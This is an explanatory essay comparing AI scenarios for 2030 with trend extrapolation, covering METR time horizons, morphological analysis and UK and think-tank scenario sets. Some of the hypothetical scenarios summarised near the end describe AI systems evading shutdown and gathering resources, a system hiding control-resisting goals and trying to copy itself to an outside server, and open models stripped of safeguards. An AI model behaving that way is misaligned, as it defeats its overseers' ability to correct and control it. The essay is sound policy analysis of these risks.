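# Scenarios of AI development to 2030 and how they compare with trend extrapolation

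## Scenarios, forecasts and trend lines: what each one claims

An AI scenario is a structured description of one possible future for artificial intelligence and of how that future comes about. Scenarios usually come in sets, and their writers often decline to say which one they expect. Governments, research institutes and advocacy groups have written many that stop at 2030. These scenarios describe what AI systems might be able to do by then, how widely people might use them, who might control them and what might go wrong. Other researchers study the same period by measuring how fast AI has improved so far and extending the trend.

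Scenarios and trend extrapolations are easy to confuse. A scenario can describe AI progress stalling without predicting that it will. A trend line extended to 2030 shows the level a measure would reach, but very little about what life would be like then. The definitions below make the difference clearer.

### How researchers measure AI progress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data, and the computing power this takes is called compute. Training compute is counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010.

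Developers pay for that growth because of scaling, the tendency of models to improve as they get more compute and data. The improvement follows a power law: if C is compute, the model's training error falls in proportion to C^(−b), for some small positive b, so every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the error. This pattern has held across several orders of magnitude. Training error is a poor measure of usefulness, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, while human experts score around 90%. Because scores have a maximum, a benchmark becomes less useful for extrapolating trends as models approach it.

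The time horizon gets round the ceiling by using human working time as its unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. (Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.) An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools, then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. In its simplest form the curve is

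p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, or h divided by 4^(1/β). Because both horizons come from the same curve, the 80% figure is not really a second measurement. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates correspond to a β of about 0.6.

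The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people misread it as the number of hours an AI system can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, clearly specified, and checkable by a program. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen and using it. The estimates can also be very imprecise. The same note gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49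 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

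METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

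### One question, four kinds of answer

A minister might ask how long a software task AI will be able to finish on its own in 2030. Here, a task's length is the time it would take a person, and AI counts as able to finish it if it succeeds 50% of the time.

A point forecast is a single value, such as "one month of work". It is the most specific kind of answer and the easiest to check, since someone can measure the horizon in 2030 and compare. But it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so the minister cannot tell a considered estimate from a guess.

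A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible answers. As an invented example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to a horizon under one month, 50% to one between a month and two years, and 40% to anything longer. No single outcome can refute that forecast. Testing it requires many forecasts by the same person or method, to see whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of advanced AI have almost no such record yet. Probability forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 2116.

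Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it forward. The familiar example is Moore's law, which The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* discusses alongside METR's chart. Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. Any extrapolation is conditional on the pace staying the same. If the horizon is h₀ today and keeps doubling every d months, it will be h₀ × 2^(m/d) after m months.

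An extrapolation depends heavily on which stretch of the past it extends. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported a horizon of about one working week in November 2026 and a recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. Extending the slower pace from 40 hours for 49 months, to the end of 2030, gives a horizon of roughly 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. The faster pace gives about 250 years. Both rates come from real measurements, and choosing between them requires a judgement that the data can't settle. It is also unclear what the larger numbers would mean. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who works on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole project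 without any feedback. There is no right answer, because METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

A scenario starts from an assumed answer to the minister's question and works out what would go with it. In one scenario, the horizon stays at a few weeks because chips and electricity run short, and firms use AI mainly for work that a person can check. In another, it reaches years, AI systems do most of the research that improves AI systems, and two or three companies own the results. A scenario claims only to be plausible, meaning that its parts are consistent and that it could develop from the present. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explicitly presents its five scenarios as tools for testing policy and treats the likelihood of each one as out of scope.

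Events can hardly prove such a scenario wrong, so it is safe to publish, but a bad one can survive for a long time. A set of scenarios can still contain forecasts, because an outcome that appears in every scenario is a prediction, however the foreword describes the set. For example, the Government Office for Science lists among its findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and they do so even in its scenarios where progress slows.

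### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario writing began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at RAND, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, where Kahn later worked, defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and says it is "not used as a predictive device". Its case for scenarios is that a story forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract argument can skip, and to notice where a decision could change the course of events. It also warns analysts against keeping to the most probable cases, since events that most observers would have found implausible happen regularly.

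Kahn's approach reached business through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in the view of its planner Pierre Wack, implicitly assumed that things would continue as before. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn led in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes an early trial at Shell's French company. The planners built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, which were whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it alone.

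Wack thought the result was close to useless. Combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious strategies that contradicted one another, and Shell's top managers could not use a later set of scenarios built in a similar way. His remedy was to separate what is uncertain from what is already settled but has yet to show its effects. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. For oil, this meant studying what each producing country would want as its reserves ran down.

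When Arab producers imposed an embargo in 1973 and the oil price jumped, Shell's planners became famous for having seen it coming. Wack was not the sole inventor, however. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits Newland and Henk Alkema with Shell's first oil-price scenarios, which went to senior executives by mid-1971. *Ghost in a Shell* treats much of the later management literature as hyperbole and argues that the scenarios were also meant to influence people. Shell passed the first batch to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. A scenario can be both a planning tool and a piece of lobbying, which matters when its writers have a stake in AI.

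*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) traces a change in the meaning of "scenario" to Wack and to Ian Wilson of General Electric. Kahn used the word for a chain of events, while Wack and Wilson used it for alternative end states, however the world reached them. Wilson's team also attached intuitive probabilities to its scenarios, which Wack's team refused to do. AI scenario writers still differ on whether a scenario is a chain of events or an end state, and on whether to give it a probability.

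### Why 2030, and four ways to get there

Kahn's 1967 book with Anthony Wiener, *The Year 2000*, covered 33 years. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) counts it among the most famous works of professional futurism. Shell's operating companies tried looking 15 years ahead. AI exercises that end in 2030 cover at most seven years if written in 2023, and four if written this year.

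Part of the reason is that AI changes quickly. The Government Office for Science chose to describe outcomes at a fixed date because any account of particular models would soon be out of date. People also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, will exist by 2030. Sarma and colleagues found that some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Forecasts by users of the forecasting site Metaculus centred on about 2033, using a fairly lenient definition. A scenario set for 2030 therefore has to take both possibilities seriously. 2030 is also a round number, which probably influences the choice more than people acknowledge.

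Four approaches to that date matter here.

- **Combining key factors.** The authors choose a few things that are both important and highly uncertain, define outcomes for each, and build coherent combinations, so that planners can test a policy against futures that differ in several ways at once.
- **Extending trends.** Researchers carry measured growth forward to find out what follows if the pace holds, and to notice early if it breaks.
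- **Telling one detailed story.** The authors commit to a single chain of events as something like a best guess, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025), which makes them spell out how each step would lead to the next.
- **Attaching probabilities or equations to several futures.** Forecasters and economists do this to compare how likely the futures are, or to calculate what each would mean for output, wages and jobs.

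## Building scenarios from key factors: the method step by step

The British government has combined key factors into AI scenarios twice. Officials built the first set in a hurry in 2023 so that it would be ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how they built it with help from more than 70 experts in universities, companies and government departments. The office published an updated set in June 2026.

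The method combines expert workshops, as described in the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit*, with morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and removing those whose parts contradict one another.

### Choosing the factors

The UK reports call key factors critical uncertainties. Workshop participants can score each candidate separately for importance and uncertainty. In the Government Office for Science's work on reaching net zero emissions, which *Net zero societies* summarises, they used a scale from −4 to +4. More renewable electricity, for example, is important for net zero but fairly certain, because trends and existing policies already point that way. Such a factor is better treated as background to all the scenarios than as something that varies between them. The exercise ended with four pathways to net zero.

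For AI, research and workshops in 2023 produced 27 uncertainties, including self-improving systems, shortages of compute and public sentiment. The office grouped them into five key factors: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It also listed drivers it considered more certain and assumed would operate in every scenario. One was that frontier models would keep getting more capable over the next few years. Capability was still a key factor because it was uncertain how fast models would improve and at which skills.

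The 2026 update broadly kept the five factors. In response to peer reviewers, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. It also moved constraints such as compute shortages from the access factor to capability. The six factors are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

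### Setting the ends of each axis

Each factor then gets an axis of uncertainty, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In 2023 the access axis ran from a market where big technology companies control most of the best models to one with many start-ups and open-source developers. The office admitted that two-ended axes were "unrealistically binary" and used them only to keep the number of combinations manageable. After choosing its scenarios, it restored the detail by scoring each one from 1 to 5 on every factor. The AI "Wild West" scenario, for example, has a capability score of 3, which falls between the two ends of the axis.

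The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030, though more extreme outcomes are imaginable. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 on capability therefore means AI that is substantially better than mid-2026 systems. It automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones. A 1 on adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 on security still includes some malicious use, since nobody could prevent all of it.

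This avoids devoting scenarios to outcomes that few people expect, but it builds a forecast into the scale. The axis leaves out, for example, a future in which AI stalls at its 2026 level. The ends can also go out of date. In 2023 the low end of the capability axis was AI limited to "call and response" with human oversight. By June 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human help, so AI had passed the old low end with more than four years to go.

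### Listing the combinations and striking out contradictions

The best guide to the next step is Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, credits the philosopher Leibniz as the first to use the approach systematically. An invented example with three factors shows how it works. Each factor has two possible outcomes in 2030:

- **Capability** is low if AI needs a person's help with long tasks, and high if it finishes them alone.
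- **Adoption** is narrow if firms use AI for a few tasks, and wide if they use it for most office work.
- **Jobs** are kept if most office workers still have theirs, and lost if AI has cost a third of them their jobs.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The group looks at two factors at a time and asks whether each pair of outcomes could exist together, rather than assessing each combination as a whole. There are three ways to pair the factors and four pairs of outcomes in each, so the group makes 12 judgements.

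Ten of the pairs look possible. Low capability can go with wide adoption, because people can use a mediocre assistant all day, and high capability can go with narrow adoption if the law or public distrust keeps firms from using it. The group might reject the other two pairs. One combines low capability with jobs lost, but AI that constantly needs help seems unable to replace a third of office workers. The other combines narrow adoption with jobs lost, but firms can't replace that many people with AI they barely use.

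| Capability | Adoption | Jobs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Narrow | Kept | Possible |
| Low | Wide | Kept | Possible |
| High | Narrow | Kept | Possible |
| High | Wide | Kept | Possible |
| High | Wide | Lost | Possible |
| High | Narrow | Lost | Struck out: narrow adoption with jobs lost |
| Low | Wide | Lost | Struck out: low capability with jobs lost |
| Low | Narrow | Lost | Struck out for both reasons |

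Five combinations remain, but one of the rejections is debatable. If a mediocre assistant lets two people do the work of three, a third of office workers could lose their jobs even though the assistant never works alone. A group that accepted this argument would restore the pair and have six combinations.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair. The first is a contradiction in terms. In a 1990s model of Swedish bomb-shelter policy, building shelters in "only largest cities" contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. The second is a conflict with what people know about the world, as in a plan to reduce earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. The third is a value judgement. Swedish fire chiefs rejected giving rescue services specialised equipment without proper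 training, which was possible but bad policy. Value judgements make sense in policy design but are risky in scenario work, because undesirable futures can still happen. Ritchey also wants groups to write down the reason for every verdict that isn't obvious, since they will soon forget it and others will ask.

Judging pairs pays off as the number of factors grows. If there are N factors and factor i has vᵢ possible outcomes, then

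number of combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

number of pairs to judge = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two factors i and j

Each extra factor multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly.

| Exercise | Factors | Outcomes per factor | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| UK method, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
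| Six UK factors, two ends only | 6 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Six UK factors, all five levels | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |

A patient group can get through 375 judgements, but nobody could weigh 15,625 futures one by one.

In 2023 the UK office tested every outcome against every other and cut its 32 combinations to 13, or about 41%. That is a high share to keep, as Ritchey finds that 1–10% is normal. He adds that models of the distant future often keep more, because it is hard to rule things out with confidence. Each judgement also has a large effect in such a small exercise. Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32 combinations, and ruling out four of the 40 pairs can leave 13, depending on how they overlap.

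Experts then voted on the 13 to help the office find five that were diverse and interesting enough. Finally, the office wrote a full narrative for each.

### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest alternative, which the toolkit also outlines, uses only two factors. The group picks the two it considers most important and uncertain, gives each two outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Shell's early trial in France had this form. For AI, a group might combine capability with adoption and get futures in which AI is weak and little used, weak but widely used, powerful but little used, or powerful and widely used.

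A minister can remember all four scenarios, and the group doesn't need software or hundreds of judgements. But every factor outside the chosen pair becomes a detail inside the stories. Six factors can be paired in 15 ways, so 15 equally careful groups could produce 15 different matrices. The choice of pair may well affect the result more than anything the group does afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that completed its own AI scenarios in April 2025, chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two dimensions.

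### Cross-impact balance analysis

Morphological analysis covers only whether two outcomes can exist together, while cross-impact balance analysis also covers whether one makes the other more or less likely, and how strongly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets. Experts score the influence of each outcome on every outcome of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes). Software then tests every combination to find those whose outcomes support one another, as the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains.

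To test a combination, analysts take each factor in turn and add up the scores that each of its possible outcomes receives from the rest of the combination. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the outcome it includes has a total at least as high as any alternative.

Here are some invented scores for the three factors used earlier. Each factor has only two outcomes, so the score for one is the negative of the score for the other. For example, +2 for wide adoption means −2 for narrow adoption.

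| If this is the case | Push towards high capability | Push towards wide adoption | Push towards jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | – | −1 | −2 |
| High capability | – | +2 | +1 |
| Narrow adoption | −1 | – | −2 |
| Wide adoption | +1 | – | +1 |
| Jobs kept | 0 | 0 | – |
| Jobs lost | 0 | −1 | – |

The +1 from wide adoption to high capability reflects the revenue that pays for better models. The −1 from lost jobs to wide adoption reflects a public backlash over the job losses.

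In the combination of high capability, wide adoption and jobs kept, the total for high capability is 1 + 0 = +1 and the total for wide adoption is 2 + 0 = +2, so both outcomes have support. The combination fails because the total for jobs lost is 1 + 1 = +2, yet people keep their jobs. If they lose their jobs instead, the combination passes, because the total for wide adoption falls to 2 − 1 = +1 but stays positive, and the other two totals don't change.

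The only other combination that passes has low capability, narrow adoption and jobs kept. Morphological analysis left five futures. This method leaves two because it requires the parts of each future to support one another, which is a much stricter condition than requiring that they not contradict one another. In an example in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), only 2 of 243 combinations are consistent.

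A single score can change the result. If the backlash against job losses is −3 instead of −1, the total for wide adoption in the high-capability future becomes 2 − 3 = −1. That future then fails, and only the low-capability one remains. The conclusion that AI progress must stall would then depend on one expert's guess about public anger.

Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, defends formal methods against the tradition of Herman Kahn, who thought that scenario writers should simply think hard about the problem. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and in practice about half of those influences matter. With three outcomes per factor, there are about 59,000 combinations. Weimer-Jehle cites a 1956 paper in which the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can reliably keep about seven interacting elements in mind. Weimer-Jehle also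 acknowledges that the method is a way to study people's mental models of reality, and that some subjectivity in the scores is unavoidable.

### The case for building scenarios this way

The UK office starts from deep uncertainty, in which people know neither the outcome nor the full range of possible outcomes. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this uncertainty. The argument is weaker for AI capability, which researchers have measured for years, than for whether governments will agree on AI standards by 2030, where there is no comparable data series to extend.

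Its next argument is that causes interact. Moderately capable models that anyone can copy, combined with weak security, might do more harm than more capable models controlled by a few careful companies. Separate forecasts of capability, access and security could all be accurate and still miss this interaction.

The office also says that scenarios expose blind spots. A full list of combinations makes people consider futures that nobody would have proposed, and Ritchey advises groups to stay open to combinations that look weird at first. This is probably the best reason to use morphological analysis instead of a brainstorm, because the list doesn't depend on anyone's imagination once the factors are chosen. Ritchey also values the process as "garbage detection". People who have to judge whether two outcomes can coexist soon notice when they have defined one of them badly.

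Because the scenarios are meant for testing policies, neither UK set includes new interventions by the UK government.

### Who chooses the factors and the final five

Morphological analysis can only recombine what people put into it. Reducing 27 uncertainties to five in 2023 meant bundling several together, and some of the bundles were questionable. The use axis ran from limited use and negative public feeling to AI embedded in daily life, public consultation and positive feeling. It therefore left out a plausible future in which people depend on AI and resent it. Separating labour displacement from adoption in 2026 undid one such bundle.

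The purpose of a scenario set also affects which futures it includes. In 2023 the office left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 on global cooperation. In 2026 the office added a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. A published set may therefore leave out futures that its developers considered possible.

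Voting is a weak way to choose the final set of scenarios, because experts may vote for the futures that interest them most and the winners can resemble one another. Adding up the differences between two scenarios' published 2023 scores on the five factors gives a rough distance between them, out of a possible 20 points. Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI "Wild West" are only 5 points apart, as are AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. The most distant pair are 13 points apart. Weimer-Jehle describes an alternative called diversity sampling, which selects scenarios that are far apart. The office could have used it to produce a shortlist for experts to discuss, though it does not measure which futures matter most to ministers.

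Who takes part also matters. Ritchey wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate. The UK office consulted people from industry, while the Centre for Future Generations excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation from its group of 20 experts. Both choices have drawbacks, because company staff may know the most about the next models and also have the most to gain from how governments imagine them.

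### Factors that depend on one another

The most serious difficulty is that the factors affect one another. In its 2026 scenarios, the UK office generally assumes that higher capability will bring higher adoption, because more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. Adoption is fairly high in all three scenarios where progress continues or accelerates. The office accepts that this assumption could be wrong. Restricted access or legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable, and fewer people might then lose their jobs.

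A future with high capability but narrow adoption deserves its own scenario, especially for a finance ministry counting on growth from AI. The 2023 set came closer to providing one, since its Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario scored 5 on capability and 2 on use. In the three-factor example, treating high capability and narrow adoption as a contradiction would remove this future and leave four others.

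Dependence between factors also makes a set look more varied than it is. If capability fully determined adoption and labour displacement, the six UK factors would amount to four, and the 15,625 combinations would shrink to 625.

The Centre for Future Generations tried to avoid the problem by choosing causally independent factors. It began with 25 and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no outcome, which gave 512 combinations. It dropped rapid uptake of AI and job losses because it saw both largely as consequences of other factors, especially what AI can do. Two of the UK office's six factors are closely related to the ones the think tank dropped. The think tank's list is tidier, but a labour ministry would probably prefer the UK's because it lets the ministry vary the outcome it cares about.

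Even the nine selected factors were not fully independent, so the think tank had to discard combinations such as an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research. One exclusion involved three factors: a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement on AI safety. Any two of these can be true together, so checking only pairs would miss the contradiction. For instance, the first two could both be true if there were an agreement and the leading developer were an international consortium. The exclusion also depends on the leading developer not being Chinese.

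Ritchey thinks analysts shouldn't remove dependent factors at the outset because, in policy problems, the contradictions between them often show where people's positions conflict. He worries more that beginners often strike out pairs connected only through a third factor, which constrains the model twice and removes legitimate futures. For example, capability affects jobs largely through adoption. A group that ruled out combining high capability with jobs being kept would lose the future in which firms leave powerful AI unused, even though that future is consistent.

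The UK's assumption describes a tendency, which morphological analysis handles poorly. Ritchey's scale has a middle rating for pairs that are possible but unlikely, but it doesn't allow one influence to outweigh another, as cross-impact balance analysis does. In the example, high capability adds 2 to the score for wide adoption. The group might add strict liability law as a fourth factor and score its effect on wide adoption at −3. If people keep their jobs, the total for wide adoption would then be −1, so narrow adoption would have more support even though AI is highly capable.

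That is a better way to treat the link between capability and adoption, but it takes more work. The direction of each influence matters, so six factors with five levels each would need up to 750 scores, each with a justification. It would take less work to score only the outcomes that appear in finished scenarios and look for weak points. Researchers have already applied cross-impact balance analysis to the emissions scenarios of the UN's climate panel, and could do the same with the five UK futures.

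## The futures described for 2030 and the factors behind them

The Government Office for Science based its five June 2026 scenarios on three paths for AI capability. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues at roughly its recent pace in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The other five factors distinguish the scenarios that share a path.

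A high score can be good or bad, depending on the factor. A 5 on distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that anyone can afford the best systems. A 5 on security means that AI mostly does what its operators intend. A 5 on labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Story | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
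|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

In both slow scenarios, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at work that a computer can check, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. On clearly defined tasks, it is about as good as a competent human assistant. It is still poor at producing new insights, finishing open-ended tasks and retaining skills learned on the job, so people sometimes have to step in.

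In the Government Office for Science's slow path, AI can complete checkable tasks that would take an experienced person days. The latest time horizon the office cited was 12 hours, from February 2026, and by November the figure was about a working week, according to Faisal. The slow path therefore seems to leave little room for further progress on this measure, although the time horizons are for a 50% success rate on tidy tasks and the office may have had more reliable systems in mind.

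In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because compute runs short, current model designs reach their limits, and there is too little good data on specialised work. The AI market also falls in 2028. Credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, though the largest technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. Developers then put more effort into products and infrastructure than into better models, and compete on price. This suits China, which has plenty of energy and manufacturing capacity, and the American lead narrows.

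Many people use AI in this story, but employers limit what it can do unsupervised because they worry about errors and legal liability. Populist parties also campaign against the technology. AI therefore adds little to economic growth. Job losses mostly affect junior staff and people who do routine work, especially in software, customer service and accountancy. Many of the remaining office workers spend the day managing several AI agents.

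In Open Frontier, AI development slows for a different reason. Conflict in East Asia and export controls restrict the supply of chips, and businesses switch to open-weight models that cost less and need less compute. This switch lowers the value of the frontier developers and causes a wider fall in the market. By 2030, American, European and Chinese providers all compete, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe.

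Cheap models that firms can adapt increase the use of AI, and also its misuse, since anyone can remove the safeguards. Criminals and governments automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find other work, often for much lower pay.

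The office presents cheap open models as a main reason why adoption scores 3 in Open Frontier and only 1 in Slow Burn. This explanation may be incomplete, because AI is also affordable in Slow Burn, and open models have partly caught up with closed ones there too, though less than in Open Frontier. Public attitudes may explain part of the difference, since opposition is considerable in Slow Burn, while people in Open Frontier like some uses of AI and fear others.

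### Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy

The Government Office for Science describes AI's abilities in these two scenarios in almost identical words. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and could automate most of what a remote worker does. With high-level direction from a person, it completes projects that would take an experienced human a month or longer. It also does a large share of AI research, but with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short.

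In Augmented Growth, several American companies build the leading systems. Dangerous incidents have frightened developers and governments into making real progress on safety, and allied countries have agreed on shared standards, though compliance is patchy and hard to check. Demand for AI exceeds what data centres and power grids can support, so organisations have to choose where to use it. People stay involved in most tasks because of this scarcity, as well as law and custom.

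Firms in this scenario mostly use AI to produce more with the staff they have. The growing AI sector creates new jobs, and better-paid workers spend more on services such as hospitality and building work. Unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. The main drawback is that many workers become so dependent on AI systems that they can no longer do their jobs when the systems fail.

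In the Transformation Economy scenario, only two American companies can afford the largest training runs, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. AI costs far less than the workers it replaces. From 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely, and humans keep the final say only on major strategic decisions. Half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. British unemployment reaches recession levels, and the fall in consumer spending cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought. Tax revenue from wages falls while welfare spending rises, and much of the profit goes abroad.

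The same AI therefore brings Britain either a boom or mass unemployment, depending on what employers, regulators and other governments do with it. This suggests that a capability forecast alone can't predict the effect on jobs. But all five of the other factors change at once, so the comparison can't show which one matters most. Augmented Growth's account of jobs doesn't seem to depend on having several leading companies rather than two. It depends much more on employers choosing to keep people involved, so firms might automate just as fast even if a government broke up the AI duopoly. A sixth scenario, with two dominant companies and cautious employers, would help separate these effects.

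### Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and improve one another rapidly. From 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, learn continuously and almost never make mistakes. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. The public uses models about six months older than the best ones.

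Each side fears that a rival with even a small lead could disable its defences, so both rush AI into critical systems. The leading American system picked up goals of resisting control and gaining influence during training, and it hides them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the concerns because they fear losing the race. People still approve the biggest decisions but struggle to understand them.

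In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels, yet a surge in investment and rich people's spending on luxuries keep the economy growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom. In Transformation Economy, lost wages cancel out growth, although in both scenarios half of displaced workers find new jobs and Britain owns little of the leading technology. Either outcome could happen, but the factor scores don't explain the difference. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the effect of automation on growth is uncertain and says that more modelling is under way.

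With six factors, two of these scenarios can be up to 24 points apart on the rough distance measure used earlier for the 2023 scenarios. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, at 8 points, even though their capability scores differ by 2. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but are 9 points apart, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are 10 points apart. The office also describes how one scenario could become another. In its outlook to 2040, Transformation Economy could suddenly produce far more capable systems once AI research is fully automated.

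### Who controls AI, and whether workers are ready

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) writes mainly for policymakers in the European Union. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios by the speed of progress and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. These two axes summarise the larger set of factors that CFG combined to build the scenarios. Each scenario has two possible endings, and which one occurs often depends on a single event or decision.

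In the scenario called Plateau, a fictional company takes a risk on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. The outcome is better if the run disappoints. In that case investors pull out, but modest and affordable AI spreads through daily life. If the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Within months a research group removes that model's safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

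In Big AI, a scenario about corporate power, five American companies dominate, and the United States restricts open models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In one ending, a European company trains a competitive model on a European-built computing cluster. In the other, Europe has no real alternative, and American companies try to weaken EU rules by threatening to withdraw. A third scenario, Diplomacy, begins with safety tests that alarm governments into a pause. It ends in 2032 with either a global licensing system or a breakdown of trust between the great powers.

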